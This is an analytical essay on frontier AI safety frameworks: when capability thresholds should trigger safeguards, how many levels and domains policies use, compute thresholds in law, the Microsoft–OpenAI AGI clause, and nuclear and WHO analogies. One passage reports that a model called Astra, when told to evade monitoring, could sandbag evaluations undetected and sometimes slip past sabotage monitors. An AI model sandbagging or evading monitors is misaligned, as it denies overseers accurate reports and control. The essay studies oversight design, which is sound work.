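The one-month figure somewhat understates how long safeguards take. OpenAI was adding to safeguards it had been improving since February, and some research runs were still on hold at the beginning of September. A company starting from nothing would need much longer. The 20-month figure is closer to an upper limit. It runs from September 2023, when Anthropic wrote that it was preparing the ASL-3 measures, to May 2025, when it first used them, and Anthropic might have moved faster if it had already had a dangerous model.

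Neither Anthropic nor Google says how long it would take to build security against the most capable states, but three years is a plausible guess. For a model that can automate AI research, Google recommends measures that may include isolating the weights, strengthening data centers and reducing the ways attackers can get in. This work can involve buildings and hardware as well as software. Even for its less demanding ASL-3 standard, Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees on security and related work.

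Some of the methods may not exist yet. Anthropic plans "moonshot" research projects to look for unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers.

With a delay this long, a capability alarm is almost useless. If models became dangerous once they could do tasks that take a person a month of full-time work (about 167 hours), an alarm set 512 times lower would go off at tasks of about 20 minutes. METR puts GPT-4 (2023) at about four minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7 (early 2025) at an hour, so the alarm would have gone off between those two releases. A developer that expects to need such security should already be working on it, with deadlines in calendar time. If the work is late, the capability threshold can then determine whether the developer may continue.

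### Early, or only just in time

There is a good case that Astra's trigger fired early, if the deadline for safeguards was the release. OpenAI acted 25 days before it was sure about the model and 27 days before release, so no customer used Astra without the new protections. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI has reported no serious harm from the model during those weeks.

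But OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, so the release was not the only deadline. On August 6, Astra already existed, and some of the work on it did not meet the security requirements that OpenAI then imposed, so the company had to pause that work. Nobody knows exactly when Astra crossed the threshold, but it may have been days or weeks before the tests that raised the alarm. By this standard, the trigger fired late, or at best just in time.

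The break-in in July supports the second reading, because OpenAI had not designated the model responsible as Critical. Constantin quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying people should "expect the unexpected" from AI. This sensible attitude is also a reason to monitor internal work well before a model reaches the top threshold.

It is also doubtful that four weeks was enough to check the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that it found this mostly by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than its predecessor. But the company was relying on monitoring as a second defense in case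 the model's training failed.

The trigger came early enough for customers but too late for OpenAI's own research environment. The pause made up for the missing lead time because the missing safeguards took only weeks to build. A delay of a few weeks was probably better than placing every model several times less capable under the same restrictions. OpenAI could also have used the High designation in February as its alarm for Critical and written the missing requirements then, which would have given it about six months to prepare.

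## Choosing how many levels and how many domains

Progress scales usually have a handful of broad levels, because the public has to remember them and use them to compare systems. Most safety policies have one or two thresholds in each of several narrow domains, because a safeguard has to match a particular harm. For example, a filter for questions about viruses won't stop a model from breaking into a company's servers.

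### Why ladders have few rungs

Levels of AGI defines six levels, and OpenAI's 2024 scale has five. Few people would remember 20, and adding levels would also put more systems at the wrong level. Suppose that systems' true abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that a test measures them with a standard error of 5 points. The test would put about 16% of systems at the wrong level if the scale had five equal levels, and about 35% if it had ten.

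With broad levels, a system can improve for a year or two without reaching the next one. Whoever maintains the scale can solve this problem by publishing the score beside the level, so that specialists can track small improvements while everyone else follows the levels.

A safety policy can have many more thresholds than a progress scale has levels, because nobody has to memorize the policy. But someone has to define each threshold, build a test that shows whether a model has crossed it, and prepare a response.

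### A level for each change in action

A good working rule for triggers is to add a level only where the required action changes. If a developer would treat two models the same way, it doesn't need a level between them, even if one is much more capable. The easiest way to apply the rule is to list the possible actions first, then find the capability at which each becomes necessary. Some domains may need three levels and others only one.

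OpenAI's removal of its Low and Medium levels in April 2025 follows the rule. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could deploy a model at either level, so no release depended on the distinction between them. METR notes that OpenAI had rated o1-preview and o1-mini Medium because they could help experts plan how to carry out known biological threats. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* reports that recent models had also reached Medium for persuasion. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework's purpose was to focus on catastrophic risks.

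One reasonable objection is that the lower levels helped people think. With four levels, outsiders had a rough scale of danger and a chart that showed where each model stood. They could ask what a Medium model could already do, and what might make that more dangerous. With only High and Critical, a model far below High gets the same rating as one just below it. Early in 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that versions of its deep research agent without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A reader who knew only that the agent was below High would miss this.

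This is a good argument for publishing more information, but a weaker one for keeping a level that requires no safeguards. The lower levels tracked progress, as a capability ladder does, even though they were part of a safety policy. OpenAI still publishes Capabilities Reports, which replaced its "Preparedness Scorecard", and could use them to show how far each model is from High. Readers would learn more from a score of 55 against a threshold of 60 than from the word "Medium".

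Lead time would have been a better reason to keep Medium. If reaching Medium had required OpenAI to start building the safeguards for High, the level would have changed what the company did and so satisfied the rule.

### Google's lower levels

Google moved in the opposite direction in April 2026, when it added two Tracked Capability Levels below its critical ones. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that Google updated for the change, explains that these levels should help the company spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. A tracked level marks a danger that already calls for a response, whereas Google's alert thresholds signal that a model may be approaching a critical level.

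One of the two covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It applies when a model's help to people with low to medium resources creates a material risk of an attack that causes "significant but not severe harm". At this level, Google must develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk and find it acceptable before releasing the model externally. At the critical level, Google must also support that assessment with a safety case, and it recommends a specific security standard for the weights. The two levels require different actions, so the new level passes the rule.

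A useful level needs its own response and a boundary that evaluators can find, and the boundary is harder to define. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, a research group on AI governance, welcomes the tracked levels but points out that Google doesn't explain the difference between significant and severe harm. The two biological levels are otherwise worded almost identically, so it is hard to tell which one a model has reached.

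Meta's policy, as METR quotes it, draws such a boundary more concretely. Meta distinguishes known medium-impact weapons from high-impact ones and describes what people would have to accomplish in each case. In one scenario for medium-impact weapons, small groups with low or moderate skills can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures, which evaluators can design a trial to test.

Google's other tracked level concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it is so able to learn about its surroundings and evade basic oversight that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk of misalignment, including in high-risk internal uses. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. This level adds a new domain rather than a lower level of an old one,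 because Google's critical levels for AI research concern how much a model speeds up or automates that research.

The GovAI reviewer calls the definition notably vague and says this is arguably the most important tracked level to get right. Google doesn't say which tests would rule out the danger, so one evaluator could decide that every current model has reached the level while another decides that none has.

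### Thresholds that do not line up

Numbered safety levels suggest that dangers arrive in groups. Anthropic's original policy relied on this idea, with one set of safeguards for each AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because Anthropic hoped to define them once it better understood more capable models. Anthropic also promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below.

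In March 2025, Anthropic dropped that promise because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It committed instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. In the same update, it split its AI research threshold into one for the ability to do entry-level research and one for the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically.

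Grouping several dangers under one level can bring in safeguards too early or too late, and separate thresholds avoid both problems. Suppose that on some general scale of capability, hacking becomes dangerous at 50, biology at 60 and automated AI research at 90. If a developer puts all three under one level at 50, it must implement the extremely demanding security that automated research requires long before that security is needed. If it puts the level at 90, it has no safeguards for hacking between 50 and 90, or for biology between 60 and 90.

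The ASL-3 security standard had a mild form of this problem. In May 2025, Anthropic explained that it associated the standard with two different threats. It worried mainly about many people using a jailbreak in the case of weapons, and about AI systems sabotaging the company from within in the case of AI research. Theft of the model weights was not the main route to harm in either case, and a standard designed for one threat would not necessarily suit the other.

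OpenAI kept the same level names across domains, but the response to "High" depends on the domain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. The framework would not require them for a model that was High for AI self-improvement but not for cybersecurity, even though such a model might be doing much of the research on its own successors. Google instead handles misalignment together with AI research.

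Anthropic's current policy deals with this more cleanly by giving misaligned AI its own threshold. It applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. Because the threshold depends partly on use, a company could cross it by giving an existing model more access.

Anthropic now has four thresholds, which it names after the dangers instead of numbering. It has also suggested adding thresholds for automated research that are earlier or easier to measure and require less demanding safeguards. This would fit the rule, and a simpler threshold below the existing one would be especially useful because Anthropic has found the existing one hard to define.

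### Which domains the policies cover

By December 2025, METR had compared the threats covered in twelve companies' policies. All but Cohere's covered biological or chemical weapons. Ten explicitly covered cyberattacks, not counting Cohere's, which covered the narrower threat of malware. Six covered automated AI research, and only Google's and NVIDIA's covered persuasion or manipulation.

The three best-known policies still differ considerably. The table uses OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and the 2026 versions of the other two. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework.

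| Domain | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical | One tracked and one critical level | Known weapons and new weapons |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Included in the levels above | No threshold |
| Cybersecurity | High and Critical | One critical level | No threshold |
| Automated AI research | High and Critical | Two critical levels | One threshold |
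| Misaligned AI | Safeguards at High for cybersecurity | One tracked level | One threshold |
| Persuasion or manipulation | No threshold | One exploratory critical level | No threshold |

A company may have safeguards against a danger even if its main policy sets no threshold for it. Anthropic, for example, has filters for cybersecurity. The GovAI reviewer also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to comply with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. But without a threshold in the main policy, readers can't tell what ability would make the company strengthen those safeguards.

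A policy can also name more domains than the company tests. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. For now, the company's evaluations cover only AI research, which it considers easier to assess and more likely to suit current models.

Persuasion is the most disputed omission. OpenAI now handles it through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. One argument for leaving it out is that society can often respond to propaganda after it appears, which would reduce the need for a developer to hold back a model in advance.

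The weakness in this argument is that persuasion can prevent people from responding to it. People whom a model has convinced may not want to undo the result, and an extremely persuasive model might convince them that it wasn't persuasive at all. This matters much less for a model that writes slightly better campaign leaflets than for one that could reliably change people's minds in long conversations. OpenAI could have kept a threshold for the second kind of model without restricting the first.

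Google agrees that manipulation would probably cause harm more slowly and that social defenses could work, but it uses these points to argue only against very costly security. It still added a critical level in September 2025 for models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in important situations, resulting in severe harm. METR also included harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, in a sample safety framework for an imaginary developer, which it based mainly on a draft of the EU Code of Practice.

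### What breadth costs

Each new domain brings another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a developer tests a harmless model in seven domains, and each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm by mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^7 \approx 0.30$$

In practice, test errors in different domains will often be correlated. A model that is good at programming will tend to do well on tests of both hacking and AI research, and an unusually helpful harness may raise its scores in every domain. The table assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and are equally correlated across all seven domains.

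| Correlation between errors | Chance of at least one false alarm | Average number of false alarms when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 13% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 5% | 7 |

With correlation, fewer models have any false alarms, but those that do have more of them on average, because the average number per model is 0.35 in every row. A developer that sees alarms in three domains at once should therefore check for a shared cause before treating them as three separate pieces of evidence.

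Making each test stricter to bring the overall false-alarm rate back to 5% would miss more dangerous models. With seven independent domains, each test's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.7%. If a dangerous model typically scores 2.5 standard errors above a harmless one, the original cut-off would catch 80% of dangerous models and the stricter one only 52%. Researchers often make this correction when they test many hypotheses at once, to avoid announcing false discoveries, but it is a poor choice when a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

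A 30% chance of some false alarm is easier to accept if each alarm restricts only the domain that triggered it. A mistaken alarm about hacking should not take biology help away from a vaccine researcher. If any alarm restricted the whole model, false alarms would do much more harm with seven domains than with one.

### What an omitted domain costs

The same figures give a rough idea of when a new domain is worth adding. Suppose, as before, that a false alarm is a loss of 1 unit and a miss is a loss of 19. Suppose also that the test catches 80% of dangerous models and has a 5% false-alarm rate. If running the test adds a loss of 0.1 units, the domain is worth adding when a new model has more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous in it.

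A poor test raises that figure. If the test caught only 20% of dangerous models, the chance of danger would have to be above about 4% for the domain to be worth adding. This gives some support to OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable before it gets its own triggers. But being hard to measure doesn't make a danger less likely, and a domain with a 10% chance of danger would be worth adding even with the poor test.

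OpenAI has a middle group, called research categories, for risks that don't yet meet its criteria. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, acting autonomously over long periods, deliberately underperforming on tests, undermining safeguards, and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and adapts to survive. The company is developing threat models and tests for them. This approach covers more risks with little extra work, but OpenAI has set no High or Critical level for these risks, so worrying results would not automatically delay a release.

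A provisional threshold with a light response would be better. For autonomous replication, OpenAI could require an expert review before releasing a model that, in a test, copied itself to another server and paid for its own computing. A false alarm would do little harm, and the company could add stronger requirements once it understood the danger.

A list of domains cannot include a danger that nobody has thought of. Google says it continues to look for further domains, and every developer should do the same after an incident that its existing categories did not cover. Until someone identifies the new danger, only a general measure can prompt a closer look.

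### How much a general score can tell

Models' scores in different subjects tend to rise together, partly because more computing power and better training methods help with many tasks at once. If the scores were perfectly correlated, a developer could use one general test to infer a model's ability in every dangerous domain. The weaker the correlation, the less useful a general score is for this purpose.

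Suppose we measure a general score and hacking ability on scales where each varies among models with a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is *r* and both follow a bell curve, then knowing the general score still leaves hacking ability uncertain by

$$\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the general score removes a little over half of the uncertainty, leaving 0.44. With a correlation of 0.7, the remaining uncertainty is 0.71. If a model's general score predicts that its hacking ability is one unit below the danger line, the chance that the ability is actually past the line is about 1% with a correlation of 0.9 and 8% with a correlation of 0.7. Under the 5% bar from the earlier example, the developer could do without safeguards only if the correlation were 0.9.

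Past correlations can also make a general score look more reliable than it is. Almost every ability has improved over the last few years, so scores on nearly any two tests will be strongly correlated across old and new models. A developer needs to know whether the correlation holds among models of the same generation. Astra scored very differently on mathematics and business workflows, which suggests how uneven one model can be, although the two tests also differ in difficulty. Specialized training can weaken the correlation further. For example, extra training on laboratory protocols might greatly improve a model's ability in biology while hardly changing its general score.

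A general score is therefore better for deciding when to look more closely than for deciding that a model is safe. Google uses general benchmarks this way when it checks a new version after post-training, and it also considers the version's size, origin and the kinds of data it handles, such as text or images. If capabilities have changed enough to undermine the earlier judgment that the risk was acceptable, Google runs a full assessment. It may also run lighter versions of its tests for specific dangers, which would help catch a model that had improved mainly in one of those areas.

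### Computing-power thresholds in law

Lawmakers have chosen an even broader measure, the computing power used in training. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The total includes later fine-tuning. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares small companies and universities.

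A regulator can check such a limit without deciding what "meaningful help" with a weapon means. But as algorithms improve, models below a fixed limit become more capable. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, as Anthropic once estimated, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take only 10<sup>25</sup> in about two years and three months. Some models below the California limit would then be as capable as models at the limit are now.

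Techniques applied after training cause a similar problem. A model trained with 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations is below the EU limit. Better tools and prompts barely change that official count, but if they improve the model as much as five times the training compute would, it will perform like a model trained with twice the limit. The AI Act allows for some of these errors. The European Commission can designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite being above the limit.

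A computing-power threshold can reasonably trigger duties that make sense for any very capable model. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. But developers can't tell from the amount of computing power whether a model can help with a virus or a cyberattack, so they can't use it to decide which filter to build.

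The California and EU laws use computing power to select developers, who then have to choose the levels and domains for the narrower thresholds they set under SB 53 and the EU Code.

Some dangerous models may never reach either limit. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, mentions biological design tools in its safety policy and notes that there has been less research on evaluating them. Such a tool could be far smaller than a leading chatbot and still help an expert design a more harmful pathogen. A general benchmark would also miss it, because the tool might be unable to write a paragraph or solve a logic puzzle. Only a biological threshold that applied to models of any size would cover it.

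## Whether one scale can do both jobs

Developers who keep a progress scale apart from their safeguard triggers need two sets of definitions and tests, and readers have to learn both. A single scale would be simpler. Each level would describe a model's general capability and also require particular safeguards. Microsoft and OpenAI tried something similar when they made payments depend on AGI, as did the World Health Organization (WHO) when it attached actions to the phases of a pandemic. In both cases, the payments or actions were eventually separated from the description.

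### The case for a single scale

The most obvious benefit of a single scale is a shared vocabulary. "High", "ASL-3" and "Critical Capability Level" come from three companies, and a reader who has learned all three still doesn't know how capable any model is in general. With one scale, a minister in one country and an engineer in another would mean the same thing by "Level 4".

A single scale could also draw public attention to safeguards. A remark about AGI makes headlines more easily than a finding about cybersecurity thresholds. If reaching a famous milestone also required safeguards, reporters would have a reason to ask whether the company had applied them. Similarly, WHO (2013) says that declaring a pandemic can communicate the need for collective global action.

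A company with two scales can also use whichever one suits its audience. It can hint to investors that it has built AGI while assuring regulators that its model is below every threshold. If the same level served both purposes, a company that claimed to have reached it would take on expensive safety obligations, so outsiders would have more reason to believe the claim.

Finally, a general level gives some warning of dangers that no domain threshold covers, because a model that matches skilled people at most cognitive tasks can probably do some harmful things that nobody has thought to test. Lawmakers already reason similarly when they use training compute to decide which models are subject to extra requirements.

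### Where the two jobs conflict

In the earlier example, a developer should apply safeguards when the probability of danger is above 5%, while judges should award a rung only when the probability is above 50%. Suppose one announcement has to do both jobs, and the same ability decides both. A false announcement now costs 2 units, 1 for unnecessary safeguards and 1 for misleading the public. A missed one costs 19 + 1 = 20. The best single bar is therefore

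$$\frac{2}{2+20} \approx 9\%$$

If the scale's maintainers announced that a model had reached a dangerous level when the probability was only 10%, nine out of ten announcements would be false, and people would soon stop believing the scale. If they waited for 50% to protect the scale's reputation, a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous would have no safeguards.

Timing creates a second conflict. If a developer needs ten months to prepare its safeguards, its safeguard threshold must trigger ten months before the danger arrives, but announcing a progress milestone that early would be premature.

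A broad level also leads to badly aimed safeguards, because a model's progress in law and mathematics could cost biologists its help.

If a level brings duties or financial losses, a company also has a reason not to claim it, even truthfully. eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) summarizes a WIRED report about an unpublished OpenAI paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". The paper seemed nearly finished in late 2024, but several anonymous sources told WIRED that people inside the company cited its partnership with Microsoft as one reason to hold the paper back. Sources believed that the paper's specific claims could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI, which it might have used as a bargaining tool. OpenAI may have had other reasons too, but a capability scale is unlikely to stay purely descriptive when a contract depends on it.

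### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

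*Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) reports that OpenAI's board had sole authority to declare that AGI had arrived. After a declaration, Microsoft could keep using existing models but risked losing access to later ones. The contract therefore gave the decision to OpenAI, which stood to gain from declaring AGI. It also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own.

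Under a later agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, made in 2023, OpenAI would reportedly achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about the agreement. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit threshold as an addition to the capability definition, and notes that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

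Profits are easier to audit than general intelligence, but the reported test was whether the systems had the *ability* to generate them, which someone would still have had to predict. Profit alone would also be a poor measure of capability. A narrow system that dominated one huge market could pass, while a general one might fail because competition kept its price low.

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The announcement did not name the experts or describe the evidence they would need. It did fix some of Microsoft's rights by date, and allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The following February, the two companies stated that the contractual definition and process had not changed. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms:

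| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's license | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No change announced |

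The new payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* describes the phrase as an apparent reference to the clause. Greg Brockman said in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports Willison's conclusion.

The amounts involved help explain why the clause was troublesome. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, so a one-year delay in verifying AGI would have been worth $2 billion to Microsoft for every $10 billion OpenAI earned that year. If the October terms had still applied when OpenAI released Astra, a panel might have had to settle the September dispute about AGI with billions of dollars depending on its answer.

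Some of OpenAI's contracts may still use the label. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* cites a report by The Information that part of Amazon's 2026 investment in OpenAI could depend on whether OpenAI went public or achieved AGI. If that condition was still in force in September, Brockman's remark was true only of the contract with Microsoft.

### What the clause can teach designers of safety rules

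Over seven years, Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI in words, reportedly added a profit figure, then added a panel, and finally tied the payments to dates instead of to AGI. They had good lawyers and a strong financial reason to agree on what AGI meant. They changed the terms partly for commercial reasons, since OpenAI also wanted to sell through other cloud providers. But the April 2026 announcement emphasized greater predictability, which a disputed milestone could not provide.

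The case is good evidence that money puts pressure on a capability label, but weaker evidence about safety triggers. Microsoft and OpenAI could replace the milestone with a date because they were dividing money. A safety rule can't rely on a date, because a model may become dangerous before or after it. The companies could also have corrected a late verdict by paying money back, but nobody can reverse a pandemic that began while a panel was deliberating.

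The incentives also differ. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, and Microsoft had a strong reason to challenge a premature declaration. With a safeguard trigger, the developer usually gains by deciding that its model has not reached the threshold, and the people at risk have no say in the decision. An independent panel could therefore be even more useful for a safety rule than for the contract, but it would have to decide quickly, and the safeguards should stay on until it did.

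### A safeguard trigger that sounds like a milestone

Google's threshold for fully automating AI research seems to weaken the case for separate scales. A model reaches it when it can do all the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. Many people would regard that as a historic milestone even if Google's policy didn't mention it. Anthropic has a similar threshold for automated research.

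The threshold is still narrower than most definitions of AGI. A model could replace a team of AI researchers while doing badly at hearing, social judgment or most other paid work. Another model could match the median skilled adult at most tasks without being able to replace a Google research team, whose members are far better than the median at their jobs. So automated research could arrive before or after Competent AGI on Morris and colleagues' scale.

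Google set the threshold because a thief could use such a model to build far more powerful AI. It therefore recommends Security Level 4, the second-highest of five levels in a scheme by the research organization RAND, even though the measures could slow innovation substantially. It adds that the whole industry would have to adopt them. But Google may accept lower security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, so reaching the threshold does not guarantee Level 4.

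The word "any" in the definition matters more for triggering safeguards than for describing progress. If it means "at least one", a model has to replace only the team whose work is easiest to automate. If it means "every", the model must also replace the team whose work is hardest to automate, which could happen much later. The first reading gives an earlier warning, and Google should state which one it intends.

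The other is the condition on cost. A model that can do a team's work at four times the team's cost is below the threshold today, but would reach it if the price of running the model fell by 75%, with no change in its abilities. This would be a strange way to gain a level on a progress scale. It makes some sense for a trigger, because cheap research labor can speed up AI development much more than expensive labor. But a wealthy government might be willing to pay four times as much, so Google needs to protect such a model before it becomes cheap.

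One capability can interest both historians and safety teams, but the two groups need separate verdicts on it. Google should act once it can no longer rule out that a model has reached the threshold, while historians can wait for proof. OpenAI reached two such verdicts on Astra's cybersecurity abilities, more than three weeks apart.

### How the nuclear industry separates the jobs

The nuclear industry has used two kinds of scale for decades. In 1990, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helped introduce the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Countries use its seven levels, which range from minor anomalies to major accidents such as the one at Fukushima in 2011, to tell the public how serious an event was. *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (IAEA, 2014) repeatedly warns countries not to base emergency responses on INES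 ratings.

At Fukushima, the earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the plant's instruments, so nobody could measure what was happening in the reactors. The loss of cooling justified at least Level 3 on INES, but the amount of radioactive material released could have justified anything up to Level 7. People living nearby needed protection long before anyone could narrow that range. Evacuation decisions also depend on the weather, how many people are in the area and how quickly they can leave, and INES does not cover all of these.

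US nuclear plants use a separate set of emergency classes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Emergency Classification* defines four: Notification of Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. An Alert gets emergency staff ready in case conditions worsen. A General Emergency starts protective actions planned in advance. Operators must declare one if an event has caused *or shortly will cause* substantial damage to the reactor core that could lead to an uncontrolled release.

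| | INES | US emergency classes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Explain how serious an event was | Start the right response |
| Evidence | What happened, once it is known | What has happened or may happen soon |
| Timing | Final rating ideally within six months | 15 minutes to declare an emergency |
| Response | Public communication | Staffing, monitoring and protection of the public |

After the declaration, the plant has another 15 minutes to notify state and county authorities, according to the NRC. The NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* states that the agency does not require plants to use INES to classify events or notify local authorities. The NRC sends ratings to the IAEA for events at Level 2 or above and for other events that attract international interest.

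The IAEA has also seen disputes over ratings when people use INES for other purposes. If the operator and regulator use it to settle how serious an event was, the operator may push for a lower rating and the regulator for a higher one. Some operators have used ratings to measure their performance, which adds to the pressure and can lead to long arguments over whether a trivial event belongs at Level 0 or Level 1.

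The IAEA also warns against inferring an event's rating from the response to it. An evacuation does not prove that a reactor has melted down. The same rule should apply to AI. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and this did not establish that the model was dangerous.

Nuclear plant operators know the physics of their reactors and can often decide on an emergency class from instrument readings, while an AI evaluation may take weeks and still be inconclusive. AI developers therefore can't adopt the 15-minute deadline for every trigger, but they can prepare as nuclear plants do, by deciding in advance which findings require which actions and who can order those actions without waiting for a conclusive result.

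### The WHO's pandemic phases

The WHO once used a single scale that both described an influenza pandemic and helped organize the response. Its 2009 guidance divided the development of a pandemic into numbered phases and listed actions for each. At phases 5–6, for example, WHO was to recommend the composition of a pandemic vaccine and switch manufacturers from seasonal to pandemic vaccine if they had not already done so.

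The H1N1 influenza pandemic tested this system the same year. Countries had prepared for a severe pandemic and struggled to adapt their plans when the disease proved more moderate. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management Guidance* (2017) reports that an independent review found the earlier planning guidance too rigid. Medical Xpress' *WHO simplifies pandemic alert system after criticism* (2013) describes harsh criticism of the WHO's handling of the pandemic and a new definition that placed more emphasis on risk, not only on spread.

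The 2013 revision reduced the scale to four phases: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. The WHO "uncoupled" these from national decisions and asked each country to act on its own assessment of the risk. The phases describe a global average, so they can be a poor guide for any one country. During the alert phase, one country may be fighting a serious outbreak while another is still preparing for its first case. A general AI level has the same weakness when a model is dangerous for hacking but not for biology.

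The WHO kept triggers for action. Its director-general can separately determine that an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", which leads to temporary recommendations to countries. The director-general can also declare a pandemic. Either step can bring regulatory actions or contracts into effect. However, "pandemic" is still the name of both a descriptive phase and a formal declaration, which invites the confusion that the revision was meant to reduce. AI developers should avoid giving a progress level and a safety threshold the same name.

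The revision does not prove that attaching actions to phases is always wrong. If H1N1 had been as severe as countries feared, people might have praised the automatic response. The review also concluded that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic, so a more cautious system would have had its own risks.

The WHO's solution also gives countries a lot of discretion. This makes sense because a health ministry knows its own hospitals and can be held accountable by the people it protects. An AI developer with the same freedom would choose its own safeguards under commercial pressure. AI scales can still usefully copy the WHO's separation of the global description from the decision to act, as long as binding thresholds replace the old link between them.

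### Using a general score to prompt closer tests

The two kinds of scale can work together if the general score triggers only more testing, and separate thresholds for each danger trigger safeguards. A large rise in the general score is a sign that a developer's earlier safety tests may be out of date. The developer then tests the new model in every dangerous domain and applies safeguards only where the model reaches a threshold.

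Google already does something close to this when it uses general benchmarks to help decide whether a later version of a model needs another full assessment. It may also run these checks on non-frontier models and skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

Suppose a developer measures general capability out of 100. It fully tests its first version, then repeats the full tests whenever a new version scores at least 5 points above the last fully tested one. Safeguards for biology or hacking apply when the upper bound on the model's ability in that field, including the safety margin, reaches 60. For versions that the developer does not fully test, the table gives the bounds that full tests would have produced.

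| Version | General score | Rise since last full test | Biology | Hacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | First version | 35 | 48 | Full tests; no safeguards needed |
| B | 65 | 3 | 37 | 54 | No full tests |
| C | 68 | 6 | 40 | 63 | Full tests; hacking safeguards added |
| D | 70 | 2 | 66 | 64 | No full tests; biology danger missed |

The rule works well for version C. The developer restricts help with hacking, and biologists can keep using the model. If a general score of 68 had automatically triggered every safeguard, the biologists would have lost access unnecessarily. If the threshold had been 70, no safeguard would have restricted C's help with hacking.

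The rule works for C only because the developer compares it with A, the last version it fully tested. C is only 3 points above B, so comparing it with B would not have triggered any tests. A developer that compared each model only with the previous version could release many slightly better models without ever repeating its safety tests. Google avoids this by comparing each version with the last one it fully assessed.

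The main benefit is that the developer can test thoroughly where it matters most. If a company produces 20 versions a year and full tests take three weeks each, testing every version would take 60 weeks. If only five versions need full tests and the other 15 get a one-day check covering each dangerous domain, the total is about 18 weeks. The time saved can go into better elicitation.

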